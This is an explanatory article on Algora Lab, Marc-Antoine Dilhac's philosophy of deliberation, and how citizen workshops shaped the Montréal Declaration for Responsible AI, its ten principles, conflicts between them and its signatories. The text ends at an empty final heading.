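# Algora Lab at Université de Montréal: AI ethics and public deliberation

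## What is Algora Lab, and why does it ask the public about AI?

Algora Lab is a research group at Université de Montréal, in Canada, that studies the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and organises public discussion about how societies should govern it. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, who teaches ethics and political philosophy at the university, founded the lab in 2019. It grew out of an earlier project of his, the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding text of ten principles. The Declaration is older than the lab, and the credit for it belongs to Dilhac, his co-authors and the university. In order, the main events are:

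- 2017: Dilhac starts the Declaration project and chairs its scientific committee.
- 2018: A university working group opens public workshops in February, and the Declaration appears in December.
- 2019: Dilhac founds Algora Lab.
- 2020: The lab and Mila, Quebec's AI research institute, run the Open Dialogue on AI Ethics (the UNESCO dialogue) on a draft text by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.
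- 2021: The lab holds workshops under the title Open Dialogue: Artificial Intelligence in Canada (the Canadian dialogue), together with a federal working group and CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.

### Ties, staff and present status

Most of the lab's institutional ties come through Dilhac. He belongs to the university's philosophy department and is an associate academic member of Mila, according to his Mila biography page, *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*. He also co-directs work on deliberation at OBVIA, a Quebec-based observatory on the social effects of AI and digital technology. CIFAR appointed him to one of its AI chairs in 2019. These chairs give university researchers long-term, dedicated funding, according to Mila's announcement of three other appointments. Some of that money may have supported the lab, but no lab budget was found to confirm this.

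Dilhac may have founded the lab in the last weeks of 2019. His slides for a talk on 24 October of that year, *Enjeux de l'éthique de la recherche en innovation numérique* (Dilhac, 2019), list three research bodies to which he belonged: Mila, the observatory and Montréal's Centre de recherche en éthique. The list doesn't include Algora Lab, though he may simply have left it out.

No staff list turns up either, so the lab's publications are the best guide to who worked there. Carl-Maria Mörch signed a guide to AI in mental health, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, as a member of Algora Lab, the university, OBVIA and Mila. The guide presents four fictional but realistic cases for readers to examine for ethical problems. Mörch and Dilhac also co-wrote *Le dialogue inclusif sur l'éthique de l'IA* (Noiseau, Lanteigne et al., 2021), an article on the UNESCO dialogue, with five other people.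 Co-authorship does not prove that all seven worked for the lab.

Web searches turn up no lab website and no publication from 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence that the lab has stopped work, since a small university group can go on for years without a web page. The latest dated text that names Dilhac as the lab's director is DeepFest's *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*, a speaker's biography for a session on 5 March 2024. In January 2026 Mila still described him as "currently" holding a CIFAR chair with the dates 2019–2024, and listed one research intern under his current students. CIFAR's *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*, a page with a 2025 copyright notice, lists him as a chairholder appointed in 2019, with no end date and no mention of a renewal. His professorship and Mila membership therefore look current, but it is unclear whether he still holds the chair.

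### Deliberation and consultation

Deliberation is discussion in which participants exchange reasons, may change their minds and try to reach a shared position. Consultation collects people's opinions without asking them to reason towards a shared position. In a poll on police use of facial recognition, each respondent answers alone and the pollster adds up the answers. If twelve people instead have to write a rule for the police together, anyone who objects to a draft must explain why, and the others must answer the objection or change the draft. *Tolérance libérale et délibération*, by the philosopher Marc-Kevin Daoust (2016), emphasizes the outcome, defining deliberation as a method aimed at action or decision, in which people talk according to a rational procedure.

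Some exercises fall in between. In a deliberative poll, a format associated with James Fishkin of Stanford University, citizens discuss an issue and then answer a questionnaire individually. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, regards this as an "interactive survey" because the participants write no proposals together. Dilhac uses the terms loosely. He has used "consultation" for the whole Montréal process, including workshops where people argued over stories about near-future uses of AI.

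The distinction matters because deliberation is supposed to give a decision authority. Leydet (2002), in *Introduction*, describes deliberative democracy as a normative theory of democratic legitimacy, meaning what entitles a collective decision to people's acceptance. On this view, counting votes is not enough, because citizens also owe one another reasons.

### From religious toleration to AI

Dilhac worked on that problem for years before he turned to technology. His doctorate, completed in Paris in 2009, dealt with political toleration in democracies, according to La Vie des idées' *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*. From 2014 to 2019 he held a Canada Research Chair in public ethics and political theory. In *De la peur à l'intolérance*, a review of a book by the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, Dilhac (2014) objected that Western democracies had been adding restrictions on religious freedom for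 more than a decade. He singled out France for banning conspicuous religious signs in schools in 2004 and the full veil in public in 2010.

His main statement is a book from the same year, *La tolérance, un risque pour la démocratie ?* He defines tolerating something as disapproving of it but choosing not to suppress it. He ties tolerance closely to democracy, which he defines as the ideal of including ideologically and culturally divided citizens in one political society. According to Saada's *Laïcité et tolérance en démocratie*, he allows exclusion only for reasons that could be justified publicly.

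The book opens by criticising a familiar defence of toleration. John Stuart Mill and Karl Popper argued that people should tolerate opposing views because open argument brings everyone closer to the truth. Dilhac replies that this treats toleration only as a means to truth, so it wouldn't protect anyone who is plainly wrong. Daoust illustrates the problem with a story in which Marie and John travel back in time and discover that Jesus never existed, but John goes on professing Christianity in public. If toleration served only the search for truth, Marie would now be justified in silencing him. Dilhac wants to protect John's freedom even though John is wrong, so he bases toleration on equal freedom of conscience, following the American philosopher John Rawls.

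From this he draws a contrast, directly relevant to AI, between scientists in a laboratory, who discuss things to find the truth, and citizens in a political discussion, who seek norms of justice and principles of decision that all of them can accept. De Briey (2017), in *Une théorie politique et faillibiliste de la tolérance*, sets out an accompanying idea of public reason, under which people speaking as citizens about what is just, whether or not they hold office, may not base their case on their private dislike of how others live.

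Questions about AI usually mix the two kinds of discussion. Researchers can test whether a system misreads the emotions on some faces more often than on others. But whether a school may use it anyway is a political question in Dilhac's sense, and expertise in machine learning gives nobody special authority to answer it. Giving experts a role while limiting it in this way seems to be the main thing his philosophy contributes to his work on AI.

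A second contribution comes from his disagreement with Rawls. Dilhac accepts that the state should not set out to favour any one conception of the good life, but doubts that institutions can be culturally neutral. Any choice of a weekly day of rest, for example, suits some religions better than others, so he defends exemptions for minorities. Algora Lab (2020) showed similar caution in its guide for communities that want to hold their own deliberations on AI. The team acknowledged cultural influences on the text and promised to adapt it to the places where people would use it.

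One critic, Daoust, points out that if participants may not appeal to their idea of a good life, some will suspect that the organisers have ruled out certain conclusions in advance, and will have a reason to stay away. He would allow every kind of view and ask only that speakers give reasons for their proposals. Another critic, De Briey, goes further and argues that theorists of justice are as fallible as everyone else, so Dilhac cannot separate toleration from the admission that we may be wrong. Either criticism would favour leaving a list of AI principles open to challenge.

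### Three reasons, and whether they require deliberation

Dilhac made his case for involving the public in testimony on the Declaration to a Canadian parliamentary committee, which openparliament.ca reproduces. He said that AI affects everyone, so everyone must have an opportunity to speak about its deployment. He added that AI raises dilemmas involving many values, which experts alone cannot settle in a diverse society, and that only a participatory process can sustain the public's trust. He was arguing against leaving the matter to experts, and all three reasons have some force against that. But the alternatives to deliberation also include surveys, which are cheaper, and elected legislatures, which already have the authority to decide.

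AI affects everyone, which is a reason to include everyone, but workshops do this badly. The Montréal workshops drew more than 500 people in person. A large poll can reach more, and a general election is open to every adult citizen. According to the House of Commons transcript, Christian Sandvig, who directs a centre for ethics and computing at the University of Michigan, asked the same committee what is so different about AI that the ordinary legislature and courts cannot handle it. He noted that legislatures often make rules about complicated subjects. He was challenging a proposed AI agency, but his question also applies to citizens' workshops.

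One reply is that periodic elections no longer guarantee inclusive or responsive government, as *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, argues. If so, citizens need some channel between elections, but a regular survey might be enough. Open discussion lets people raise questions the organisers never thought of, whereas survey respondents mostly answer questions somebody else wrote. But people could also raise their own questions at a public hearing, which wouldn't ask anyone to seek agreement.

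The argument from conflicting values supports deliberation much more strongly. As an example, Dilhac told the committee that privacy is in general a matter of human dignity, but may count for less in medicine if using the data helps to improve patients' health and each individual consents. A poll that asked people to choose between privacy and health would miss this compromise. Pollsters could test it only after somebody had thought of it, and people with different values are well placed to discover what conditions would satisfy one another. On Dilhac's account of politics, the losing side is also owed a reason to accept the result, which a tally of opinions doesn't provide.

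A parliament can also meet this test, at least in principle. Its members are mostly not AI experts, they disagree about values, and they debate in public. So the argument rules out government by experts but leaves open whether citizens outside parliament should deliberate too. The answer may depend on who would otherwise be left out. The Montréal group wanted what Dilhac called the "field expertise" of citizens and of people who deal with AI in their work, and his writing on toleration gives him grounds to worry about rules that suit the cultural majority. Both considerations favour forums that recruit people whom legislatures under-represent, rather than forums made up of self-selected enthusiasts.

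openparliament.ca also records a blunter worry from a committee member, who said that most people misunderstand AI and asked how involving them would avoid repeating and amplifying the public's existing biases. The lab's response is partly education. Dilhac, Mai, Mörch and colleagues wrote their guide to deliberation, in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, partly to improve digital literacy, so that people understand the issues before they debate them. Algora Lab also professes confidence in people's ability to formulate the principles that should organise their society, a premise of its work that experience could count against.

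The claim about trust is the hardest to accept as it stands. Dilhac called participation a necessary but not sufficient condition of trust, and he gave the committee no evidence. Passengers board aircraft under safety rules they never discussed because they rely on inspectors and a long record of safe flights. Enforceable law might earn the same confidence for AI. A survey probably would not, since people don't learn whether a developer deserves trust by being asked for their opinion. It is plausible, though, that people have one more reason to trust rules if they know that citizens like themselves helped write them. But most people will hear about the workshops rather than attend them, so the effect depends on what the organisers publish and whether anyone in power acts on it.

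Dilhac coupled this last reason with a criticism of industry. Companies are important stakeholders, he said, but they "must stop wanting to write the ethical principles" in place of citizens and experts, and must leave legislation to parliaments. He considered the attitude widespread and damaging to trust. His objection follows from his view of public reason, since a firm that drafts the rules for its own products can easily present a private interest as a common one. A speaker whom the House of Commons transcript leaves unnamed gave Facebook's terms of use as an example of private rule-writing. The speaker said the terms let the company collect information about people through other firms' applications, and that users agreed with a click to a contract they had no time to read. Dilhac wants citizens to shape the ethical principles, but he leaves lawmaking to elected representatives.

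### A deliberative ethics of research

In his October 2019 talk, Dilhac applied the same reasoning to AI research. He began with two studies that he considered ethical failures. Wang and Kosinski had used more than 35,000 photographs of faces to train a neural network to infer sexual orientation. Dilhac asked where the pictures came from, where the researchers kept the data on people's sexuality, and what would happen to the data after the project ended. Wu and Zhang had tried to infer criminality from faces. Dilhac called this a return of physiognomy, the old belief that a face reveals character.

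He took the 1964 Declaration of Helsinki on medical research and the 2017 Asilomar principles for AI as precedents. He then asked whether research ethics concerns only researchers, and proposed opening it to civil society. In his view, approval by an ethics committee is not enough. A project also needs researchers from several disciplines, including some competent in ethics, and non-academics with a stake in the work, such as patients, their families and the professionals who care for them. People with no connection to the project are "desirable", and could join through occasional workshops or a standing citizens' panel. He illustrated the value of including such outsiders with Stanford's Autism Glass project, which used software that recognises emotions in faces. Patients and families might speak for the device's users, but he asked about everyone else's point of view.

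This proposal is more modest than what he told Parliament, which was that democracy requires giving everyone a voice. The difference may be that a single research project affects fewer people than the deployment of AI across a society. The proposal is also easier to carry out, since a hospital can find twelve affected families more easily than a cross-section of the public.

Researchers need ethics approval to survey people, because respondents are human subjects. Dilhac wanted to move from surveys to participation, in which citizens help do the science and write its ethics, and he asked whether researchers should still seek approval for that. The question matters in practice when a research team wants to reuse what people said during a deliberation as data. He recommended obtaining participants' consent, anonymizing the records, and holding the discussions on neutral ground, such as a public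 building.

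## How did citizens help write the Montréal Declaration?

Experts wrote the first version of the Montréal Declaration, and the public then tested and extended it. On 2 and 3 November 2017, Université de Montréal and the Fonds de recherche du Québec, a public research funder, held a forum in Montréal on the socially responsible development of AI. Specialists in fields from basic science to the humanities attended. At the close, the organisers presented a preliminary declaration and invited the public to work on it. This version contained a preamble and seven values, with a sentence on each.

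The values were well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. Under privacy, for example, people using AI should have access to their personal data and to the types of information an algorithm draws on. Under knowledge, AI should promote critical thinking and protect people from propaganda. Nine people drafted the text, among them Dilhac and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The team explained in its June interim report, Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable (2018), that it kept the wording simple and uncontroversial so that public deliberation could interpret and complete it. In this method, which the team called co-construction, experts draft principles, then citizens, stakeholders and experts revise and extend them together.

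Dilhac directed the project with Christophe Abrassart, a professor in the university's School of Design. Dilhac led the committee that developed the Declaration, and Abrassart led the citizen deliberation, according to Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*. Dilhac also belonged to Abrassart's working group, and the two men led the analysis of the results with Pascale Lehoux, a professor of public health. The workshop method drew heavily on Lab Ville Prospective, the design laboratory Abrassart co-directed.

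### Why the team chose many small groups

The team expected two objections to involving the public: that people know too little about AI, and that demagogues could play on their prejudices. It answered with four conditions. Groups should be as diverse as possible, participants should receive reliable information first, the discussion should be moderated, and the organisers should repeat the exercise with many groups.

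The argument for repeating the discussions draws on the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. He showed that a majority is more likely to be right than any one of its members if each member is right more than half the time and they judge independently. If each person has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of eleven about 75%. But if each person has a 40% chance, larger groups do worse. The team reasoned that nobody can guarantee that a very large public is competent enough. Discussion with good information can make people more competent, though it makes their judgments less independent, and holding many separate discussions brings in more people.

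This argument is weaker than it looks because the groups, though separate, received similar introductions and the same kind of booklet, so they could easily share a mistake. Condorcet's result also assumes that there is a right answer, and according to Dilhac, citizens in a political discussion aren't looking for one. The result might therefore give some confidence in what the groups thought could go wrong with AI, but it offers much less support for their choices between values.

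Experts were meant to have a limited role. Ethicists were to clarify the issues and tell participants when an argument was mistaken or biased, and specialists in computing, health or law were to supply facts. The team also wanted experts to join the discussion tables as ordinary citizens, because it thought this would reduce their professional biases and their authority over other participants. It had some reason to worry about authority, since an ethicist who is allowed to call an argument biased has considerable influence over a small group.

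### Inside a workshop

There were two main formats. Citizen cafés lasted three hours, took place in public libraries and were open to anyone. Two full-day workshops, one at the Société des arts technologiques in Montréal and the other at the Musée de la civilisation in Québec City, brought citizens together with experts and stakeholders. Both formats followed much the same steps:

1. The organisers introduced AI and its ethical problems, for half an hour at a café and an hour at a full-day workshop. One of their examples was Melody, a medical chatbot that makes diagnoses from the symptoms a user describes.
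2. Each table read a prospective scenario, a short story about a plausible near-future use of AI, which served to start the ethical discussion. The team wrote 18 of them, all set in Quebec in 2025. In one, a man named Olivier learns that one of his 126 "digital twins", people with similar health profiles, has received a diagnosis of depression.
3. Participants wrote down the ethical issues they saw, discussed them, and chose two or three as priorities.
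4. They proposed measures for 2018–2020 that would help to prevent the problems. They then picked an initiative and wrote the front page of an imaginary newspaper announcing it in 2020.

A facilitator ran each table. The cafés had six to ten people per table according to the interim report, and five to eight according to Université de Montréal. In an ordinary "world café", people move between tables at intervals, but the Montréal team kept each person at the same table so that the discussion could go deeper. Participants had a booklet with the seven values, a glossary and examples of possible recommendations.

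The team asked participants to jump to 2025 and back so that they would imagine a future controversy while there was still time to act, and then work out what Quebec should do in the next two years. A story also gives people with no technical background something specific to disagree about.

### One table and the self-driving car

The scenario on self-driving cars takes place in two Montréal boroughs that give such cars priority. The cars normally travel at 25 km/h, but may go 50 km/h on certain main roads at rush hour. The city has lined those roads with barriers to keep pedestrians from crossing. To protest against losing the street, cyclists throw themselves in front of the cars. They know that an "altruistic" setting makes the software protect the greatest number of people, even if that means harming the passenger. Robin, worried about his partner Samia, secretly changes her car to a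 "selfish" setting. The car then hits a protester, Laurène, and injures her badly.

Eight people discussed the story at a café in a Montréal library. They were interested in new technology and also walked or cycled with their families. In the first stage, they wrote questions on Post-it notes and grouped them under the Declaration's values. They asked whether people would become too dependent on the cars, whether rich and poor districts would get different roads, and whether someone could trace every journey. They also asked whether hackers could take over whole fleets, and proposed security as a principle missing from the seven.

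After about 45 minutes, the citizens voted on priorities with coloured stickers. Under security, they chose the danger that someone might hack the centralised system. The system posed a dilemma because it could keep traffic smooth for everyone but leave the network vulnerable. Under justice, they chose social exclusion, for example if cars had VIP settings for some people and worse ones for journeys in poor neighbourhoods. Their third priority, which combined well-being and autonomy, was the loss of spontaneous travel and freedom of movement, along with location tracking.

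The second stage produced six proposals, of which the interim report presents three:

- training in collective vigilance, on the model of a driving licence;
- a committee of several parties, with the power to make decisions, to deal democratically with incidents and injustices;
- an evaluation of the city's urban plan during the transition to self-driving cars.

For their front page, dated 13 March 2020, the group imagined Quebec's public libraries opening a first workshop in "autonomous mobility literacy". It would teach people how to share the street, how self-driving cars' algorithms are set, and how to get involved in the city's decision-making committee.

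The team was pleased that the group had looked beyond accidents. It contrasted the discussion with the Moral Machine, an MIT website that presents self-driving cars through the trolley problem, in which someone must choose who dies. The contrast is fair, but the group had help, because Abrassart's team considered the trolley problem too narrow and had designed the scenario to open a discussion about sharing the street. The setting may also have influenced the outcome, since a group that met in a library ended up with a programme for libraries. The participants themselves seem to have connected the cars' settings to social class and come up with the demand for a committee that could make decisions rather than only advise.

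The interim report's other worked example came from a table of about ten researchers and experts, including someone who worked for a union, who discussed a logistics company that might cut a third of its jobs. The report describes only one person at the table as a citizen, and she had already attended a library workshop. The group's front page announced a joint interministerial committee, a C$2 billion insurance fund for people who need to retrain, and a C$10 billion fund for digital literacy. The team counted tables like this one together with the library tables and often called all the participants "citizens", so its totals do not show separately what people without professional expertise wanted.

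### Who took part

The number of events depends on the period counted. The interim report gives about fifteen workshops, with more than 500 participants, between February and April 2018. The Montréal Declaration's calendar, *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)*, lists 14 sessions between 16 February and 27 April. In his testimony on openparliament.ca, Dilhac counted over 20 public events and workshops in eight months, including some in Paris and Brussels, but also gave more than 500 participants. About 50 union officials and employees attended a single event that October, so the participant figure was probably not updated and is best read as a minimum.

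University faculties and research centres recruited people who developed or used AI. Partner organisations reached the wider public through their websites and social media, but the libraries' local efforts mattered most. Participants were not chosen at random, so most were people who already wanted to talk about AI.

The team reported nearly equal numbers of men and women, though its chart covers only 227 people, split 122 to 105. A large majority of participants had post-secondary education and were between 19 and 34, making the group younger and better educated than the population of Quebec. Their occupations fell into fifteen categories, from public administration to transport, and 34% of respondents gave more than one. The team had also called for diversity of social background and ethnic origin, but its profile of participants doesn't cover income or ethnicity.

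Four of the nine people who drafted the preliminary version, including Dilhac, are also listed as participants in the workshops that discussed it. This fits the plan to seat experts among citizens, but it makes the distinction between authors and public less clear.

Two philosophy students, Pauline Noiseau and Xavier Boileau, ran discussions outside the libraries that were shorter and freer than the main workshops. On 25 April, they brought secondary-school students and retired people together at the Maison d'Haïti, a community centre in Montréal, to discuss a scenario about a smart refrigerator. The group talked about cooking as a relationship between people, with its "touch of love", which nobody had raised in other discussions of the same scenario. This is only one example, but it supports the team's claim that different people notice different problems.

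### What the tables wanted

The interim report covers 45 tables in five sectors: health, smart cities, education, justice and work. After each table chose its priority issues, the team sorted the issues by value. Responsibility came first, with 29 tables, followed by autonomy (26), privacy (25), well-being (23), knowledge and justice (21 each) and democracy (16). An issue could belong under several values, so the counts average more than three per table.

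The differences between sectors matter more than the overall ranking. Ten of the 12 health tables prioritized responsibility, and all five work tables prioritized justice. Seven of the 11 smart-city tables prioritized democracy, but only one health table did. The overall ranking could have been different with more work tables and fewer health tables.

Participants at the 45 tables made 190 proposals. By the team's own count, 34 tables proposed legal provisions, 29 proposed training for everyone and 26 proposed independent bodies to oversee AI. All three ideas had support in every sector, which may be what the team meant when it wrote in its summary that every table agreed on them. Participants also suggested a right of appeal to a human judge, ethical certification for medical AI, and a board for connected devices modelled on Quebec's rental board. Most wanted AI to remain a tool, with a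 human making the final decision.

Only 13 tables asked for participatory mechanisms such as further co-construction or public consultations. Participants had spent an afternoon or a day deliberating, yet they asked for laws far more often than for more deliberation. They may have seen public discussion as a way to obtain rules rather than as a substitute for them.

People could also contribute in writing. Just over 80 answered a 35-question online questionnaire, and nearly all agreed that an autonomous weapon should not kill a human being. Most distrusted private companies, but some considered them a protection against political control of AI. There were also 15 written submissions. In one, Ariane Quintal, Matthew Sample and Eric Racine warned that the Declaration could drift towards technocracy instead of real democracy. The warning has some basis, because the team's procedure gave expert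 committees the job of developing the workshop proposals and writing the recommendations.

### Does writing principles endorse the technology?

Some participants and observers had a more basic objection. They suggested that by writing principles to guide AI, the team was endorsing both AI and the belief that technology can organise society. They asked why the team didn't focus on criticising AI instead.

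The team accepted its critics' point that earlier technologies had given people good reason to distrust innovations and their promoters. But it replied that deploring AI's effects on social life might not stop innovation or change its course. The Declaration was meant to steer AI's development, so the team asked its critics to join the deliberation rather than undermine the effort.

The reply assumes much of what the critics dispute, that AI will spread regardless of what they say. And if public criticism cannot change AI's course, it is hard to see why a non-binding text would. The team's best answer is that principles can lead to laws and professional codes, and the team did call for the debate to move to where politicians and regulators make decisions.

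The workshops leaned towards accepting AI. The introduction ended with the question of how society should be organised to make ethical use of intelligent machines, and in the scenarios, the arrival of these machines was a given. Some participants still proposed a moratorium, people at some tables wanted to nationalise AI, and one participant remarked, "Just because you can doesn't mean you should." The organisers had also used Melody to ask whether society should build medical chatbots or train more doctors. Participants could therefore reject a particular use, but the format would have made it harder for a group to reject AI altogether.

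### From seven values to ten principles

The interim report came halfway through the process, and the team planned further sessions from September 2018 on subjects the first scenarios had barely covered, including the environment, propaganda, autonomous weapons and the arts. Representatives of cultural organisations met on 25 September, followed by a workshop in Paris on 9 October and the union event on 17 October. The Montréal Declaration's calendar lists who met but does not show what they changed in the text.

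By then the team had already identified five possible new principles. The table compares them with the original values and the final Montréal Declaration.

| Preliminary value, November 2017 | Suggestion, June 2018 | Final principle, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | None | Well-being |
| Autonomy | None | Respect for autonomy |
| Privacy | None | Protection of privacy and intimacy |
| Responsibility | None | Responsibility |
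| Democracy | None | Democratic participation |
| Justice | Split into diversity and equity | Diversity inclusion; equity |
| Knowledge | None | No separate principle |
| None | Environment | Sustainable development |
| None | Prudence | Prudence |
| None | Transparency | No separate principle; mostly under democratic participation |
| None | None | Solidarity |

The split of the justice principle is most clearly connected to the workshops. Participants talked about discrimination and about sharing the benefits of AI, and the team concluded that these were separate problems. Prudence came from participants' doubts about whether AI systems were reliable and secure. Transparency came from their wish to understand and challenge automated decisions, although participants twice warned that openness could help hackers. The final text kept the demand for intelligible and justifiable decisions but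 placed it under democratic participation.

The evidence that citizens prompted the environmental principle is weaker. The interim report quotes one participant, who complained that "we forget to talk about" the environmental side of storing so much data, which suggests the subject had rarely come up. The research team did not report how many discussion tables raised each of the proposed principles. It chose the ones it found most relevant, based on the concerns citizens raised across all the discussions.

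Two changes have no clear origin in the June results. The final Declaration includes a principle of solidarity, which was not among the suggestions. Dilhac later told Parliament that this principle set the Declaration apart from other documents. Participants' worries about losing human contact in medicine and teaching are a plausible source, since the principle protects human relationships, but it could equally have come from the drafting committee or the autumn sessions. Knowledge disappeared as a heading even though 21 tables had given it priority, five more than democracy, which remained a heading. Its concerns with critical thinking and propaganda moved to the principle of autonomy.

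The university launched the finished text on 4 December 2018. In *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Mila gave its support and invited all citizens to sign. The university's press release, *Developing AI in a responsible way* (2018), lists eight recommendations alongside the ten principles. Several resemble what the tables had proposed, including an independent organisation for citizen scrutiny, a policy for auditing and certifying AI systems, and education in digital technology. None of the eight explicitly calls for new legislation, which more tables had wanted than any other measure. Dilhac told Parliament that the full set contained 35 recommendations, so the shorter list may have left out the legal ones.

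## What does the Declaration require, and what has it changed?

The Montréal Declaration has a preamble and ten principles, each of which opens with a general requirement. Dilhac told Parliament that it also has 60 sub-principles for applying the principles.

| Principle | General requirement |
|---|---|
| Well-being | AI must help the well-being of all sentient beings to grow |
| Respect for autonomy | AI must increase people's control over their lives and surroundings |
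| Protection of privacy and intimacy | AI and data-collection systems must not intrude on private life |
| Solidarity | AI must be compatible with bonds between people and between generations |
| Democratic participation | AI must be intelligible, justifiable and accessible, and subject to democratic control |
| Equity | AI must contribute to a just and equitable society |
| Diversity inclusion | AI must not reduce social and cultural diversity or the choice of ways to live |
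| Prudence | Everyone who develops AI must anticipate harm and act to avoid it |
| Responsibility | AI must not lessen human responsibility for decisions |
| Sustainable development | AI must be compatible with strong environmental sustainability |

Few people would object to any of these principles, but the sub-principles are more contentious. One treats people's online activity as labour that creates value, and another gives everyone a right to disconnect in private life. Some address problems that generative AI later made common. For example, users should be able to tell whether they are talking to a chatbot or a person, and nobody may use AI to imitate someone's voice to manipulate others.

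### The most specific clauses

Under the principle of democratic participation, a bank that uses AI to decide on loans should always be able to justify a refusal in language the applicant understands. It must disclose the most important factors behind the decision, in the form people would expect from a human loan officer. "Your debts are too high for your income" could be adequate if debt was one of the main factors, but "The model scored you 41" would not be. The system's creators must also be able to understand how it reaches decisions. That is much harder with deep learning, where a network can have millions of numerical settings that no engineer chose.

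The rules on code are stricter for governments than for companies. Relevant authorities and stakeholders must be able to check the code of any algorithm, public or private. When a public authority uses an algorithm to make decisions, everyone must have access to the code, unless misuse would create a high risk of serious danger. A tax agency that uses software to choose whom to audit would probably have to publish the code, even if that helped some people evade tax. But the code of a machine-learning system reveals little about its decisions, which depend mostly on the training data and the settings learned from it. These rules mention neither, so a taxpayer asking why the software picked her would learn more from the duty to give reasons.

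If a decision affects someone's life, quality of life or reputation, a human being must make the final choice "where time and circumstance permit", and that choice must be free and informed. An automatic emergency brake is clearly exempt. A welfare office with too few staff might also claim the exemption, since the text doesn't define "circumstance". An official who approves 300 recommendations a day formally makes the final choice each time, but can't be well informed about most of them.

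The Declaration makes no such exception for killing. Human beings must always make the decision to kill, and may not transfer responsibility for it to an AI system. This rules out a weapon that selects and attacks people on its own, even if it would react faster than a soldier. The rule is less clear about a commander who sends a drone to attack anyone it finds in a certain area, because he has decided to kill but has not chosen whom.

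The Declaration's oddest clauses concern blame. Only humans can be responsible for decisions that follow from an AI system's recommendations. Yet if a reliable system causes harm while being used as intended, it is "not reasonable to place blame" on its developers or users, so some injuries would be nobody's fault. That is defensible if victims are compensated anyway, as people hurt in road accidents are under Quebec's no-fault insurance. The Declaration contains no compensation scheme, though a solidarity clause about sharing risks more equitably could support one. Bretel (2023), in *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité*, interviewed about ten signatory organisations, one of which did not accept the exemption from blame and held that designers should answer for every consequence of their algorithms.

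### What to do when principles conflict

Dilhac told Parliament that the principles have no order of priority and that circumstances determine which is most relevant. According to the preamble, readers must interpret them coherently and take account of the social, cultural, political and legal context. The Declaration therefore leaves readers to weigh the principles without a formula.

In Dilhac's example of how this is meant to work, the privacy of medical data counts for less if patients benefit and consent. A hospital might want to use patients' records to develop software that detects heart disease early. The requirement that patients benefit comes from the principle of well-being, and selling the records to an advertiser would not meet it. The requirement that they consent comes from the principle of autonomy. The rest of the privacy principle still applies, so the hospital must keep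 the data confidential and may not refuse digital services to patients who want to keep control of their data. Dilhac added that a bank might face different privacy rules.

This example leaves out the hardest cases. Someone who freely shares her data has not lost control of it, and the privacy principle includes a freedom to donate data to research, so her choice barely conflicts with privacy. The conflict becomes serious if a patient refuses, or if the hospital needs twenty-year-old records of people it can no longer trace. Dilhac's consent condition would then stop the project however many lives it might save. That may be the right answer, but it gives consent a priority that an unranked list of principles cannot justify. The signatories' comments that Bretel collected include a partial solution for genetic disease, which is to tell patients what their close relatives might lose if the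 patients don't share their data, and then let the patients decide.

Two of the Declaration's principles also conflict over openness. AI research "should remain open and accessible to all", according to the principle of democratic participation. But under the principle of prudence, it is wise to restrict access to an algorithm if its misuse is highly probable and would endanger public health or safety. A developer can often respect both by publishing the findings and withholding the program. Regulators could still inspect the program, since the Declaration gives them access to private code and to the safety tests a system must pass before sale.

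This solution fails when a published description is enough for someone else to rebuild the system. Restriction should then probably take priority, because a specific exception would mean nothing if the general rule always overrode it. But the exception is too narrow, because it covers only probable misuse. Misuse of software that could help someone engineer a dangerous virus might be improbable in any given year and still kill millions of people. The general principle of prudence, which is about anticipating harm as far as possible, would support restricting such software. The Declaration also does not specify who should estimate the probability, so in practice the decision is left to the developer, who may have commercial reasons to release the system or to keep it secret.

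Bengio, who helped write the Declaration, assessed it with Luccioni in *On the Morality of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They praised it for going beyond theory with proposals such as audits and certification, but concluded that the bridge between theory and practice "has yet to be built". They also asked how to resolve conflicts between principles such as fairness and sustainability. Training a system for longer on more data may make it work equally well for all groups, but can also increase greenhouse gas emissions. The Declaration's wording helps a little, since AI must not discriminate, while its hardware must "aim for" the greatest energy efficiency. A developer should therefore look for the least wasteful way to build a fair system, but the wording doesn't settle whether the system is worth its emissions at all.

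### Legal status and signatories

The Declaration has no legal force. Dilhac compared it to the Declaration of Helsinki, which is also non-binding, and told Parliament that his team was working to turn the principles into industrial standards and human rights for a digital society. The Helsinki declaration has practical force because ethics committees and medical journals adopted it, so a researcher who ignores it may be unable to start a study or publish the results. No comparable bodies hold AI developers to the Montréal principles.

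Norms can still influence people they don't bind. In arguing for a ban on autonomous weapons, Luccioni and Bengio noted that American companies stopped making anti-personnel mines although the United States never signed the 1997 treaty against them. But that treaty had 133 signatory countries by their count and created legal duties for those that joined, while the Montréal Declaration creates no legal duties.

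The Montréal Declaration's page *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration* listed 306 organisations in spring 2026, up from 277 in an earlier copy of the page. The signatories include the City of Montréal, Quebec's financial and privacy regulators, several professional orders and the Quebec Liberal Party. Individuals can sign separately, but the signing page, *I sign the Declaration*, gives no total for them, and no reliable figure turned up elsewhere.

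The 306 entries cannot be counted as 306 institutional commitments. One is the "Embassy of the Republic of Užupis to Munich", named after an artists' district of Vilnius that playfully declared independence. Another is simply "Prof", from Morocco. The earlier copy listed one company twice, as Prologue.AI and Prologue AI. A postdoctoral researcher signed an entry for McGill University and may not have had authority to commit the university. The site seems to publish what people enter in a form.

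Signing the Declaration is a public promise, and nobody appears to monitor whether signatories keep it. The signing page sets out no duties, deadlines or reporting requirements, and mentions no checks. A typical entry gives the signatory's name, position, mission and address, but no plan for applying the principles.

Some of the best-known signatories also had close ties to the authors, so their signatures are weak evidence that the Declaration persuaded anyone new. The site prominently features Mila, IVADO (a Montréal data science institute) and Imagia (a medical AI company). *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec* (Colleret and Gingras, 2020) reports that Bengio was scientific director of Mila and IVADO and helped create Imagia.

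### What organisations have done with it

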